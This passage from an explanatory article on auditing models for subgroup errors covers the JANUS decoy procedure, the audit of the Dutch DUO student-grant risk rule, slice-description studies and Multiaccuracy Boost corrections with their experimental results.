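If 20% were the true rate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 20% lies outside the 95% interval. The auditor doesn't need to resample or estimate the spread separately.

In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 examples, the 95% intervals were right 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the unscaled bootstrap. A faster variant took about two seconds to run what appear to be 2,000 repetitions of a test with 4,000 examples and ten groups, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes. A single bootstrap audit would therefore have taken about 1.5 seconds, so the saving matters mainly to auditors who run the test very many times.

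The method's other guarantees are weaker. Tang and colleagues' proof that it controls false flags covers only groups that don't overlap. The method also issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the test fails to detect a disparity, as Himmelreich's optimist would. With 50 people and a true error rate of 30%, a test of whether the rate exceeds 20% misses the disparity about 57% of the time, so the group would be certified more often than not. Cherian and Candès certify a group only if the data rule out a disparity larger than the tolerance.

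The formula also treats the comparison rate as exact. On COMPAS, Tang and colleagues estimate that African-American defendants marked high-risk were 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants marked high-risk. That interval omits the sampling error in the white defendants' rate. The bootstrap includes this error because it re-estimates the rate in every resample.

A follow-up, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), requires the error in the comparison rate to be negligible. It offers one test for formally declaring a violation and a more sensitive one for early screening, where missing a problem may be worse than a false alarm. With the paper's settings, the screening test raises an alarm 12.6% of the time for a group exactly at the tolerance, and the formal test does so 5% of the time. Part of the screening test compares two random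 halves of the same group, which produces alarms 5% of the time whatever the disparity. By the paper's large-sample formula, the screening test detects 38% of disparities one standard error above the tolerance. An ordinary one-sided test with the same 12.6% false-alarm rate would detect 44%, so the simpler test seems preferable.

### JANUS and its decoys

Repantis and colleagues' procedure, JANUS, combines a shuffle with a held-out check. The auditor first lists yes/no properties of the examples, without looking at the errors, and splits the examples in two. In one half, used for the search, JANUS measures how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the examples. Each decoy applies to as many examples as the original property but has no real link to the errors.

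JANUS uses the decoys to set the smallest gap threshold at which chance would account for an estimated 10% or less of the real properties that exceed it. For example, if six of ten real properties and 8 of 200 decoys exceed a threshold, chance would account for about 10 × 8/200 = 0.4 of the six, or 7%. A property that passes must also show a gap of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, in the held-out half.

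The researchers built a task in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to find codes by following links between tables. JANUS confirmed six patterns in 160 questions. Five involved long chains of lookups, so they are probably one weakness described five ways. The error rate was 65% for long chains and 7.5% for short ones. The sixth pattern was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. In 200 other random splits of the same answers, the long-chain pattern passed every time, but the least stable of the six passed only 132 times.

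JANUS confirmed no groups on the two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, although SliceLine had returned groups with high error rates on both. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to permutation p-values with the same 10% limit and held-out check, gave the same results as JANUS on all three datasets.

To count false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that no real pattern remained. The table shows how often each method still confirmed at least one property.

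| Dataset | Properties | Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 10 | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. With so few decoys, a high threshold can easily exclude all of them, which makes the estimated share of false findings zero. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys cut the false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. The standard method found the same patterns with fewer false reports, so these experiments give an auditor no reason to prefer decoys.

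### When an audit finds nothing

Repantis and colleagues also planted a single real pattern in simulated data, using 80 examples to search for it and 80 to confirm it. JANUS confirmed a gap of 10 percentage points 3.3% of the time and a gap of 15 points 8.7% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time, or about 46 points with the sample sizes from LongBench v2. The empty results on the benchmarks therefore don't rule out large failures.

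An auditor who reports no findings should state what the audit could have found. For the lender's 1,500 set-aside loans, the table gives the smallest average residual that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, again assuming a typical spread of 0.42.

| Group's share | Members | One group tested | Ten groups tested, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 150 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
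| 5% | 75 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If this audit finds nothing in the ten groups it tests, the auditor has reasonable evidence that no tested group with 10% of applicants has an average error of 13 points, but only weak evidence that no tested group with 5% of applicants has an average error of 10 points.

Even these figures overstate how well the whole audit works, because they assume the search has already picked the right group. The auditor can measure the whole procedure by raising a chosen group's scores by 0.10 in a copy of the data, rerunning both the search and the test, and repeating this for many groups and random splits. If the audit finds the added error in only 3 of 100 runs, finding nothing in the real data is almost no evidence that errors of that size are absent.

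## Working out who is in the group

Suppose the lender's auditor has confirmed that the model over-predicts by nine points for applicants in the South area who have lived at their address for less than two years. The lender can act on that description, but a court or regulator will want to know whether these applicants are disproportionately migrants, women or young people. To find out, the auditor can read the rule that defines the group, look at the highest-scoring cases, ask some of the applicants, or compare the group with official statistics.

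### Reading the rule and asking people

If a short rule defines the group, the rule already describes its members. For a cluster, or a group that an auditing model found, the auditor can write a description by comparing members with the whole sample, one feature at a time. For example, 70% of the group might be renters, compared with 30% of all applicants. Giving the group a name such as "migrants" requires knowledge that isn't in the table, and local knowledge can mislead. Even if 60% of the South area's residents are migrants, the share among recent arrivals who apply for loans could be much higher or lower.

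Asking people, with their explicit consent, is more reliable. Suppose 40% of the group the audit found and 20% of other applicants are migrants. With 100 answers from each, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a few hundred answers are enough to show that migrants are overrepresented in the group.

Refusals are a bigger problem than sample size. If migrants everywhere are half as likely to answer as other people, the shares appear to be 25% and 11%, so the difference is still in the right direction. But if only the migrants inside the found group are less likely to answer, and do so a third as often as other people, their apparent share falls to 18% and the difference disappears. That could easily happen if the organisation asking the question has treated them badly.

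### The Dutch student grant checks

The best-documented attempt to name a group from official statistics concerns DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. DUO paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and between 2012 and 2023 it used a simple rule to help decide whose address to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

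risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment).

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those living nearer their parents got more points. The adjustment, which was often zero, depended on the student's age in different records and on how long they had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk".

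A 19-year-old living 1.5 km from her parents got 85 points. Without an adjustment, her score was 102 in the lowest levels of vocational education and 68 at university, so she was high-risk in both cases. If she lived 30 km away, she got 25 points, and no type of education made her high-risk. DUO staff then went through lists of students in order of score and chose whom to visit.

The rule did not use migration background, and DUO did not record it. Journalists first identified the affected group through the students' lawyers. Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports that the journalists spoke to 32 lawyers, whose files covered 376 cases. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, 98% of the court cases about reclaimed grants involved students with a migration background.

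Court cases are a poor sample because they include only students whom DUO penalised and who then challenged the penalty in court. In May 2024, the national statistics office supplied firmer figures on the origins of students in each group that DUO asked about. The non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed them in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("preventing bias", 2024). In 2014, students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be high-risk under the rule. That background covers students who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was, but not those for whom only their grandparents migrated.

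Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, then asked whether a search without any data on origin would have found the same students.

### How the clustering works

They used hierarchical bias-aware clustering, a method that Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya had published in 2021 for finding badly served users of recommendation systems. The auditor first chooses a bias measure for each person. Here it was 1 if the rule made the student high-risk and 0 if not. The method then proceeds as follows:

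1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one in which the bias measure has the largest standard deviation.
3. Split that cluster in two according to the students' features.
4. Keep the split if at least one part has an average bias measure no lower than the whole cluster's, and both parts have at least a minimum number of students.
5. Return to step 2 until there is nothing left to split.

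For the third step, Holstege and colleagues used k-modes, a clustering method for categorical data. It represents each cluster by the most common value of every feature and assigns each student to the cluster whose values differ least from the student's own.

The standard deviation of a yes/no measure is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of ones. It is 0.50 when the rule flags half of a cluster and 0.17 when it flags 3%, so the method repeatedly chooses clusters that mix flagged and unflagged students. The bias measure affects only the choice of cluster, because the split depends on the features alone. If two kinds of student have similar records but very different flag rates, k-modes does not use the difference in flag rates to separate them.

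The first condition in step 4 is always met, because a cluster's average lies between the averages of its two parts, so at least one part has an average as high as the whole cluster's. In practice, the minimum cluster size determines when the splitting stops. Holstege and colleagues tried minimums of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and kept the one that gave the best-separated clusters in cross-validation.

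### The three clusters

The analysis covered 214,599 students who received the grant in 2014. Holstege and colleagues built the clusters from 80% of them and set aside the other 20% for testing. They placed each test student in the cluster with the most similar description.

| Cluster | Students | High-risk | Non-European background (estimate) | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University, far from parents |
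| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational education, close to parents |

In the test data, the rule flagged 49.5% of cluster 3 and 14.0% of everyone else. Cluster 2's rate was only two percentage points below everyone else's, but the difference was still statistically significant because the cluster had 24,650 students in the test data. The test was also easy to pass, because the rule computes its flags from the same features that define the clusters, so the flags contain very little chance variation that the clustering could have overfitted.

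The clustering never used migration background. The researchers added it afterwards from the official statistics, which gave the share of students with a non-European background in each combination of education, age and distance. There are 4 × 5 × 8 = 160 combinations, and each falls entirely within one cluster. The share for a cluster is therefore

Σ (students in the combination / students in the cluster) × share in the combination,

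with the sum taken over the cluster's combinations. The statistics cover all the students, so the result is close to a direct count. The statistics office rounds its figures to the nearest ten and withholds very small groups, which adds a little error.

Cluster 3 had by far the highest share of students with a non-European background, but it was not the same as that group. About 59% of its members had a Dutch or European background, and it contained only about 35% of the students with a non-European background. About half of those students were in cluster 2.

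An auditor who knew only the figures in the table would therefore underestimate the disparity. Weighting each cluster's flag rate by the cluster's share of each group gives a rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else. The rates calculated from the counts in Algorithm Audit's report are 37% and 16%, so the estimate from the three clusters captures less than half of the gap. Applying the same weighting to all 160 combinations should recover most of the remaining gap, since students in the same combination nearly always get the same score.

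The description of the worst group also changed with the settings. In an earlier run with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, Algorithm Audit found a worst cluster of 27,196 students, 53% of them high-risk. All of them were in the higher levels of vocational education. Students at the lowest levels were in other clusters, although they had the highest education factor and 63% of them had a non-European background. Defining the affected group by that worst cluster would have left out the students most likely to belong to the group.

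Repeating the analysis on 38,976 students from 2019 gave two clusters. The rule flagged 46% of students in the first cluster, where an estimated 36% had a non-European background, and 17% in the second, where an estimated 14% did.

### What the audit could not measure

The audit measured which students the rule flagged, but not which of those flags were wrong. Calculating a residual requires a true outcome, and only 3,179 students had one because DUO had investigated so few. In simulations, Holstege and colleagues found that a model's predictions often differed significantly between clusters even when the true outcomes did not. Flag rates can also differ when the true outcomes differ, so the rates alone don't show which groups the model gets wrong.

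The available outcomes are hard to interpret. DUO visited 2,810 of the 2014 students and concluded that 1,240 had misused the grant. Algorithm Audit's figures imply that DUO reached this conclusion for about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and 17% of the others. But staff had chosen whom to visit, and Erasmus Magazine reports that students won a quarter of the court cases. Algorithm Audit concluded that it could not determine from the data whether students with a non-European background misused grants more often, and that the random sample DUO had also checked was too small to help. In any case, these students were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

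The clusters used the same three features as the rule, which made the problem unusually easy to find. Anyone with access to the formula could have seen that it penalised vocational students who lived near their parents. Clustering would be more useful for a model that the auditor cannot inspect, or for features that affect decisions indirectly, but this audit tested neither case.

It also examined only the first stage of the process. Among high-risk students in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be on the staff's list for a visit. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and suggested that work instructions, such as one that exempted student houses, could be responsible. The clustering data had no column for housing type, so a search of the visits could have missed a disparity that arose this way.

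The researchers excluded 34,050 students whose distance from their parents was unknown, because the rule gave them no risk score. Some were refugees or other migrants whose parents had no known address. About 38% of the excluded students had a non-European background, compared with 19% of the students in the analysis. The exclusion changed the direction of the 2019 result. Across all grant recipients, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be high-risk. Among students with a known distance, the rule flagged about 48% of those with a non-European background and 34% of everyone else.

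### Describing what a group of images has in common

There are no published statistics on clusters of photographs, so someone has to look at the examples and describe what they share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people get this right. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and searched its errors with two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot resembles Domino but clusters images using the model's own representation of them together with its confidence.

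Each tool supplied 20 slices, four for each of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The researchers added 20 groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of the 60 groups, without knowing the source of each group. For each one, they saw 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

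To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they fitted the description, then picked by hand up to 40 that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the same object. They excluded 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, leaving 136 to judge.

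| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices looked just as coherent as Domino's, but about half the hypotheses based on them were wrong.

Coherence did not predict correctness within the two tools' slices either. The rank correlation between the number of images that matched the description and whether the hypothesis was correct was 0.06. Hypotheses were correct 60% of the time when at least 15 of the 20 images matched, compared with 61% overall.

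The reason is probably that the tools choose images partly because the model got them wrong, as with Domino's clusters of false negatives. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of trains in snow, and the model misses 27% of them, the same as for trains in general. A tool can build a slice of 20 of these photographs that includes 16 of the 54 missed trains. Every image in the slice shows snow and the model misses 80% of the trains in it, even though snow makes no difference to the model's accuracy.

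People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave the same description for only a quarter of the tools' slices, and for 30% each gave a different one. If an auditor asks one colleague to describe a slice, another would often describe it differently.

The percentages depend on how the researchers defined a typical photograph. CLIP's top 100 photographs of broccoli were easy, and the model was right on 88% of them, compared with 58% of all broccoli photographs. A hypothesis could therefore count as correct even if the model was right on 68% of the photographs matching it, which is better than its average for broccoli. Johnson and colleagues chose this comparison because CLIP tends to return easy images for the hypotheses too. When they compared with all photographs of the object instead, fewer hypotheses passed, but Domino still did best and random errors worst.

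An auditor can run the same check on the images set aside earlier. Someone who has not seen the model's predictions marks the images that fit the description, and the auditor compares the model's error rate on those images with its error rate on the rest.

### Groups that match no protected category

The best description of a group sometimes uses attributes that discrimination law does not cover. An example is "vocational students who live near their parents". The main protected attributes in EU law include race, sex, religion, disability and age, but not education or distance from home.

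The description can still have legal consequences if it is a proxy for a protected group. EU law calls it indirect discrimination when an apparently neutral practice puts such a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 case about Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers. The EU's Court of Justice held that the rules indirectly discriminated against women, who made up more than 80% of those workers. The DUO clusters could not have supported a similar argument without the official statistics.

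A group may also need more than one description. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) classifies DUO's profiling as both racial discrimination and discrimination based on socio-economic status. The second description also covers vocational students of Dutch origin, whom the first leaves out. In June 2026, a Dutch state commission advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in its services altogether, arguing that sorting people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a prohibited distinction (Advalvas, *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’*, 2026).

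If no protected group is over-represented, the finding may not amount to discrimination, but the model's scores for these people are still wrong. The lender can correct the scores of recent arrivals in the South area without knowing their ethnicity. Identifying the group matters more when someone has to decide whether the law was broken, whom to notify or what caused the errors.

### Acting on the wrong name

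Giving a group the wrong name can waste money and cause new errors. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that believes its self-driving car misses stop signs in snow. The company might delay the launch in snowy regions or send cars there to collect more photographs. If snow isn't the problem, the real failure remains, and retraining on the new photographs may make the model worse in other conditions.

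Naming the group incompletely can be just as unhelpful. Suppose DUO had concluded that its rule was unfair to vocational students and had set every education factor to 1.0. The 19-year-old living 1.5 km from her parents would still have scored 85 and remained high-risk, because most of her score came from distance. Living near one's parents was also associated with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit reports that, among all students in 2014, 42% of those living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background, compared with 11% of those living more than 50 km away.

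Age could have misled DUO in the opposite direction. Students with a non-European background tended to be older, and made up 43% of students aged 25 to 50. Because the rule gave younger students more points, DUO could have described the harmed group as "young students" and removed age from the rule by giving everyone the points of a 19-year-old. This would have raised the older students' scores and increased the disparity that DUO was trying to remove.

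## Correcting the predictions with what the audit found

The lender could correct the scores of recent arrivals in the South area by subtracting nine points from each, without knowing who they are. But audits often find several overlapping groups, and correcting one changes the residuals of the others. If the lender later lowers the scores of all renters, recent arrivals who rent will receive both reductions, and their scores may end up too low.

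Kim and colleagues designed Multiaccuracy Boost to handle overlapping groups. It corrects the scores for the strongest pattern in the residuals, trains a new auditing model on the corrected scores, and repeats these steps until no strong pattern remains. This is post-processing, which means changing a model's outputs without retraining it, so an organisation can use it on a classifier rented from another company.

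### The algorithm line by line

The method needs the classifier's original scores, labelled examples from outside the training data, a way of training auditing models, a tolerance α and a step size η. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Split people by the original prediction into those with scores of at most 0.5 and those with higher scores. This gives three sets to search: everyone, the predicted negatives and the predicted positives.
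2. In each set, train an auditing model h to predict the current residual, f(x) − y.
3. For each of the three models, compute the average of h(x)(f(x) − y), counting people outside the set as zero, and keep the model with the largest average.
4. If that average is at most α, stop and return the current scores.
5. Otherwise, update the scores of everyone in that model's set and return to step 2 with a fresh sample.

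The split in step 1 never changes, even if a later update carries someone across 0.5.

For step 5, the algorithm's listing states only that the new score is proportional to e^(−ηh(x)) times the old one. The appendix supplies the missing normalisation. The factor multiplies the odds, f/(1 − f), and the method then converts the new odds back into a score:

new odds = old odds × e^(−ηh(x)), new score = new odds / (1 + new odds).

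The scores therefore always stay between 0 and 1, without the clipping that the kernel correction needs.

To score a new applicant, the lender runs the original model and then applies every stored update in order. The updates add up on a logarithmic scale, so the final log-odds are the original log-odds minus η times the sum of the auditing models' outputs. With ridge regression, each output is a weighted sum of the features, and so is their total. So however many rounds the method runs, a ridge correction is one weighted sum for people the classifier originally predicted positive and another for everyone else. Trees can build up more complicated corrections.

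Step 3 of the listing also measures the pattern on the same sample that trained the auditing model, so chance patterns can keep the updates going after the real ones are gone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method eventually overfits if the auditing model is flexible enough. An auditor can hold back part of the correction sample and stop updating when the results on that part no longer improve.

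### Three updates with numbers

In the earlier tree example, the worst cell contained a quarter of the lender's applicants and had an average residual of 0.15. Suppose everyone in it has a score of 0.60 and 45% of them repay. The auditing model outputs 1 in this cell and 0 elsewhere, with η = 0.2 and α = 0.01.

The original odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The first update multiplies them by e^(−0.2), or 0.819, which gives new odds of 1.228 and a new score of 1.228/2.228 = 0.551.

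| | Odds | Score | Mean residual in the cell | Share × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.500 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.0375 |
| After update 1 | 1.228 | 0.551 | 0.101 | 0.0253 |
| After update 2 | 1.005 | 0.501 | 0.051 | 0.0128 |
| After update 3 | 0.823 | 0.452 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

After the third update, the value for this cell is far below α, and no other cell's value exceeds 0.005, so a search of single cells stops.

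The first two updates improve the scores without changing any yes/no prediction. The third moves everyone in the cell below 0.5, and the error rate drops from 55% to 45%. The scores are now right on average, but if the lender approves only applicants above 0.5, it rejects the whole cell, including the 45% who would have repaid.

Updates of this size change confident scores slowly. An applicant with a score of 0.99 has odds of 99, and one update lowers the score only to 0.988, so bringing it below 0.5 would take 23 updates. Training the auditing model on the derivative of the log-loss instead, as in the face experiments, corrects confident scores faster. Kim and colleagues proved that the number of rounds then grows only with log(1/α), provided the auditing model can predict the derivative closely.

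### How many rounds the proof allows

For the ordinary version, the proof tracks the average log-loss. One update lowers a person's log-loss by at least

ηh(x)(f(x) − y) − η²h(x)².

Each update reduces the average log-loss by at least ηE[h(x)(f(x) − y)] − η². In the proof, the method updates only when its estimate of that expectation is at least 3α/4. The estimate may be off by up to α/4, so the true value is at least α/2. Choosing η = α/4 makes the reduction at least (α/4)(α/2 − α/4) = α²/16. Log-loss cannot fall below zero, so the method must stop within 16ℓ/α² updates, where ℓ is the original average log-loss.

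With ℓ = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the bound is 80,000 updates. Each update is supposed to use a fresh sample, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 3.4 million examples for estimating 1,024 test functions to within α/4. The lender would therefore need about 270 billion loans in total. Kim and colleagues say that they made no effort to tighten the bound and that reusing data can avoid the need for fresh samples.

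In three experiments, they needed 5, 7 and 50 rounds, but they took much larger steps than the theorem allows, with η = 1 on the income data. In the lender's cell, it would take about 180 updates at the theoretical step of 0.0025 to do roughly what three updates did in the table. The proof therefore shows that the method must end when the steps are small enough, but it does not cover the larger steps used in practice.

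It also concerns log-loss rather than mistakes. In the abstract of the version published in 2019, Kim and colleagues write that the algorithm "improves overall accuracy at each step", but a lower log-loss does not guarantee higher accuracy. If an update lowers the scores of a whole cell, someone who scored 0.52 and does repay can fall below the threshold and be newly misclassified.

By contrast, Bruns-Smith and colleagues proved that their single ridge correction always reduces the largest correlation in the sample it was fitted on.

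### The software uses a different update

MCBoost, a free R package, makes Multiaccuracy Boost easy to run, but its source code, *Multi-Calibration Boosting*, multiplies the score instead of the odds and clips the result. With η = 0.2 and h = 1, one update lowers a score of 0.60 to 0.491 instead of 0.551, which is enough to change the decision. With h = −1, a score of 0.90 becomes 1.099, which the package clips to 1.

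A score of 1 means complete certainty, so the log-loss becomes infinite if even one example with that score has a true label of 0. Such scores are not rare. In mlr-org's *Example 0*, the first example in the package's tutorial, three of the eight predictions on new data are exactly 1.

By default, the package runs at most five rounds with η = 1, reuses the same data in each round and uses a tolerance of 0.0001. mlr-org warns that the correction is often very aggressive and tends to overfit. It suggests fewer rounds, smaller steps, cross-validated auditing models, or a new sample in each round.

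The tutorial's income example shows what can happen outside the theorem's conditions. In the third and fourth rounds, the package updated the predictions for people with low scores, because that group had the largest correlation between the auditing model and the residual. That correlation rose from 0.0016 to 0.0020 and then to 0.0025. The package stopped at its limit of five rounds without meeting the tolerance. An auditor who uses the package should check the printed correlations before trusting the result.

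### The do-no-harm bound

Correcting one group can make predictions worse for another. Kim and colleagues proved a limit on this damage. Take a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population, and suppose the search tests both this group and its negative. If α ≤ βγ, then

new error rate ≤ 3 × old error rate + 4β.

To see where the 3 and the 4 come from, consider the members whom the original classifier predicted positive, and measure everything as a share of the whole group. Let e be the share who were predicted positive but are truly negative, which is the original error among these members. When the method stops, their net under-prediction is at most β. Every true positive whom the new model calls negative has a score of at most 0.5, so contributes at least 0.5 to the under-prediction. Only over-prediction for the true negatives can offset that, and it cannot exceed e. The new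 false negatives are therefore at most 2β + 2e. The original errors may also remain, so the new error among these members is at most 3e + 2β. The same argument applies to the predicted negatives, so the total error for the group is at most three times the old error plus 4β.

The argument works only because the method searches the predicted positives and predicted negatives separately, so new false negatives in one set cannot cancel out false positives in the other.

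The smallest β the theorem allows is α/γ, so the limit is loose for small groups. The table assumes an original error rate of 5%.

| Group's share | Limit at α = 0.01 | Limit at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 35% | 17% |
| 5% | 95% | 23% |

Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and do not expect errors to rise at all. But the bound is even weaker for an unrecorded group, because the search can rarely test such a group exactly. The average distance between the closest test function and true group membership adds to α, as it does for multiaccuracy itself.

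*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower set of groups. People submit a group together with a model that does better on it, and the organisation accepts the submission if it lowers the overall loss by at least ε/2, which can happen at most 2/ε times. In the simple version, a later update can undo an earlier repair. A second version checks each new model against all the groups already repaired and keeps their errors from rising by more than a small amount, but it doesn't protect groups that nobody has submitted.

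### Balanced faces

The main experiment used the gender classifier and the parliamentary portraits from the earlier sections. Kim and colleagues corrected the classifier using 855 of the portraits and tested it on the other 415. With ridge regression on the autoencoder's representation, the method stopped after five rounds.

For comparison, they retrained the last two layers of the network on the same 855 portraits. This worked better than the other kinds of retraining they tried, but it requires access to the network's internals. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

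| Group | People | Errors before | After correction | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 88 | 35 (39.8%) | 11 (12.5%) | 6 (6.8%) |
| Light-skinned women | 96 | 5 (5.2%) | 1 (1.0%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| Dark-skinned men | 104 | 1 (1.0%) | 3 (2.9%) | 2 (1.9%) |
| Light-skinned men | 126 | 0 (0.0%) | 1 (0.8%) | 0 (0.0%) |

The correction removed 28 errors on women and added three on men. That is a large improvement for a method that used 855 labelled portraits and no information about skin type. Retraining did better, leaving 9 errors in total, compared with 16 after the correction. Kim and colleagues report that with a smaller audit sample, the correction did better than retraining, both overall and for the groups that started with the most errors.

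Some of the gain may have little to do with skin type. The classifier was trained on celebrity photographs, and its error rate was 1.6% on those but 9.9% on the portraits. The correction and the test both used portraits from the same collection, so the method could also learn how official portraits differ from celebrity photographs. The experiment does not show how well the corrected classifier would work on a third kind of photograph.

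### Unbalanced faces, and the men who paid

Kim and colleagues also corrected the same classifier with LFW+a, a collection of faces whose demographics resemble those of the training data. Only 21% of the people in it are women and 4.9% are Black. The method stopped after seven rounds, and the test used 6,880 images. The figures that follow are error rates in per cent.

| Group | Before | After correction | After retraining |
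|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Other women | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| All women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Black men | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Other men | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| All men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The correction halved the error rate for women but more than quadrupled it for men. Because men make up 79% of the test images, even a small increase in their error rate adds many errors. The correction made about 171 fewer errors on women and 136 more on men, a net reduction of only 35 errors across 6,880 images.

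The preprint reports that the correction reduced overall error from 5.4% to 4.1%, but the rates for women and men imply a corrected error of 4.9%, as do the rates for Black and non-Black people. The same check reproduces the overall figures for the original and retrained classifiers, so the 4.1% is almost certainly a mistake that makes the net gain look larger. If the correct figure is 4.9%, the classifier's second-to-last layer, at 4.5%, has the lowest overall error of the three representations on these faces, rather than the autoencoder. The table also swaps two population shares, giving 18.8% for Black men and 2.7% for non-Black women, although Black people of both sexes make up only 4.9% of the set.

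The published version omits this experiment, so it doesn't correct the figure or show the larger rise in men's errors. It instead emphasizes that accuracy on light-skinned men did not fall significantly. Kim and colleagues have released code that uses the LFW+a images, so anyone with the images could try to determine the correct figure by rerunning the code.

The do-no-harm bound permits the rise in men's error from 0.7% to 3.2%. Three times 0.7% is 2.1%, so an error of 3.2% requires a β of at least 0.28 percentage points, which corresponds to an α of about 0.002 for a group of this size. With α = 0.01, the bound would have allowed men's error to reach 7.2%, so the name "do no harm" overstates the guarantee.

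The results on the two face sets probably differ because the "predicted male" half contained a larger share of women in one set than in the other. Among the portraits, about 40 of the 269 people classified as men were women (15%), compared with about 334 of 5,731 in the unbalanced set (6%). A ridge regression raises the "female" score of every image that resembles the misclassified women, so when women are rarer in that half, more of the images whose scores it raises are of men.

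*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making better-off groups worse off solely to reach parity, which does nothing directly for the worse-off. The men's errors don't fit that definition, because Multiaccuracy Boost never compares groups and the updates that harmed some men were the ones that helped women. But this distinction doesn't help a misclassified man, and the better test is whether women could have gained as much with less harm to men. Retraining shows that they could have, since it brought women's error to 11.2%, practically the same as with Multiaccuracy Boost, while adding about 65 errors on men instead of 136. Someone with access to the network could therefore have avoided at least half the harm.

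The correction removed 171 errors and added 136. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of those errors, which the counts don't measure. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the correction should see both counts, because an overall error rate reflects only the difference between them. After the correction, men's error rate was still less than a third of women's.

### Invented diseases in UK Biobank

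Kim and colleagues built a harder test using data from 40,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health research database. They kept 60 real features for each person but invented the disease labels, using a different polynomial for each of four groups. The polynomial had degree 1 for older women, 2 for younger women, 4 for older men and 6 for younger men. They trained a neural network on 32,000 people and corrected its predictions with decision trees fitted to another 4,000, and neither the network nor the trees received age or sex.

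The baseline was a separate network for each group, trained on the 4,000 audit examples. It did use each person's group. The figures are again error rates in per cent.

| Group | Share | Before | After correction | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 15.0 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Younger women | 24.6 | 24.9 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| Older men | 19.7 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Younger men | 40.7 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
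| Everyone | 100 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

The correction improved predictions for every group, and most for the worst-served group. The older women had the simplest formula, yet the network did badly on them, presumably because they were the smallest group and it had mostly learned the other three patterns. A small tree can learn a simple formula more easily, so the experiment's design may have favoured the correction.

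An error rate of 26.5% is still high. The method has to infer from the remaining features which formula applies to each person, so it cannot correct differences that those features don't reflect. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) found in simulations of a closely related method that, without features related to the groups, the correction was effectively the same for everyone and therefore repaired none of the differences between the groups. When given the division into four groups, even an auditing model that could only add a constant became more effective.

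### Income, where white men gained most

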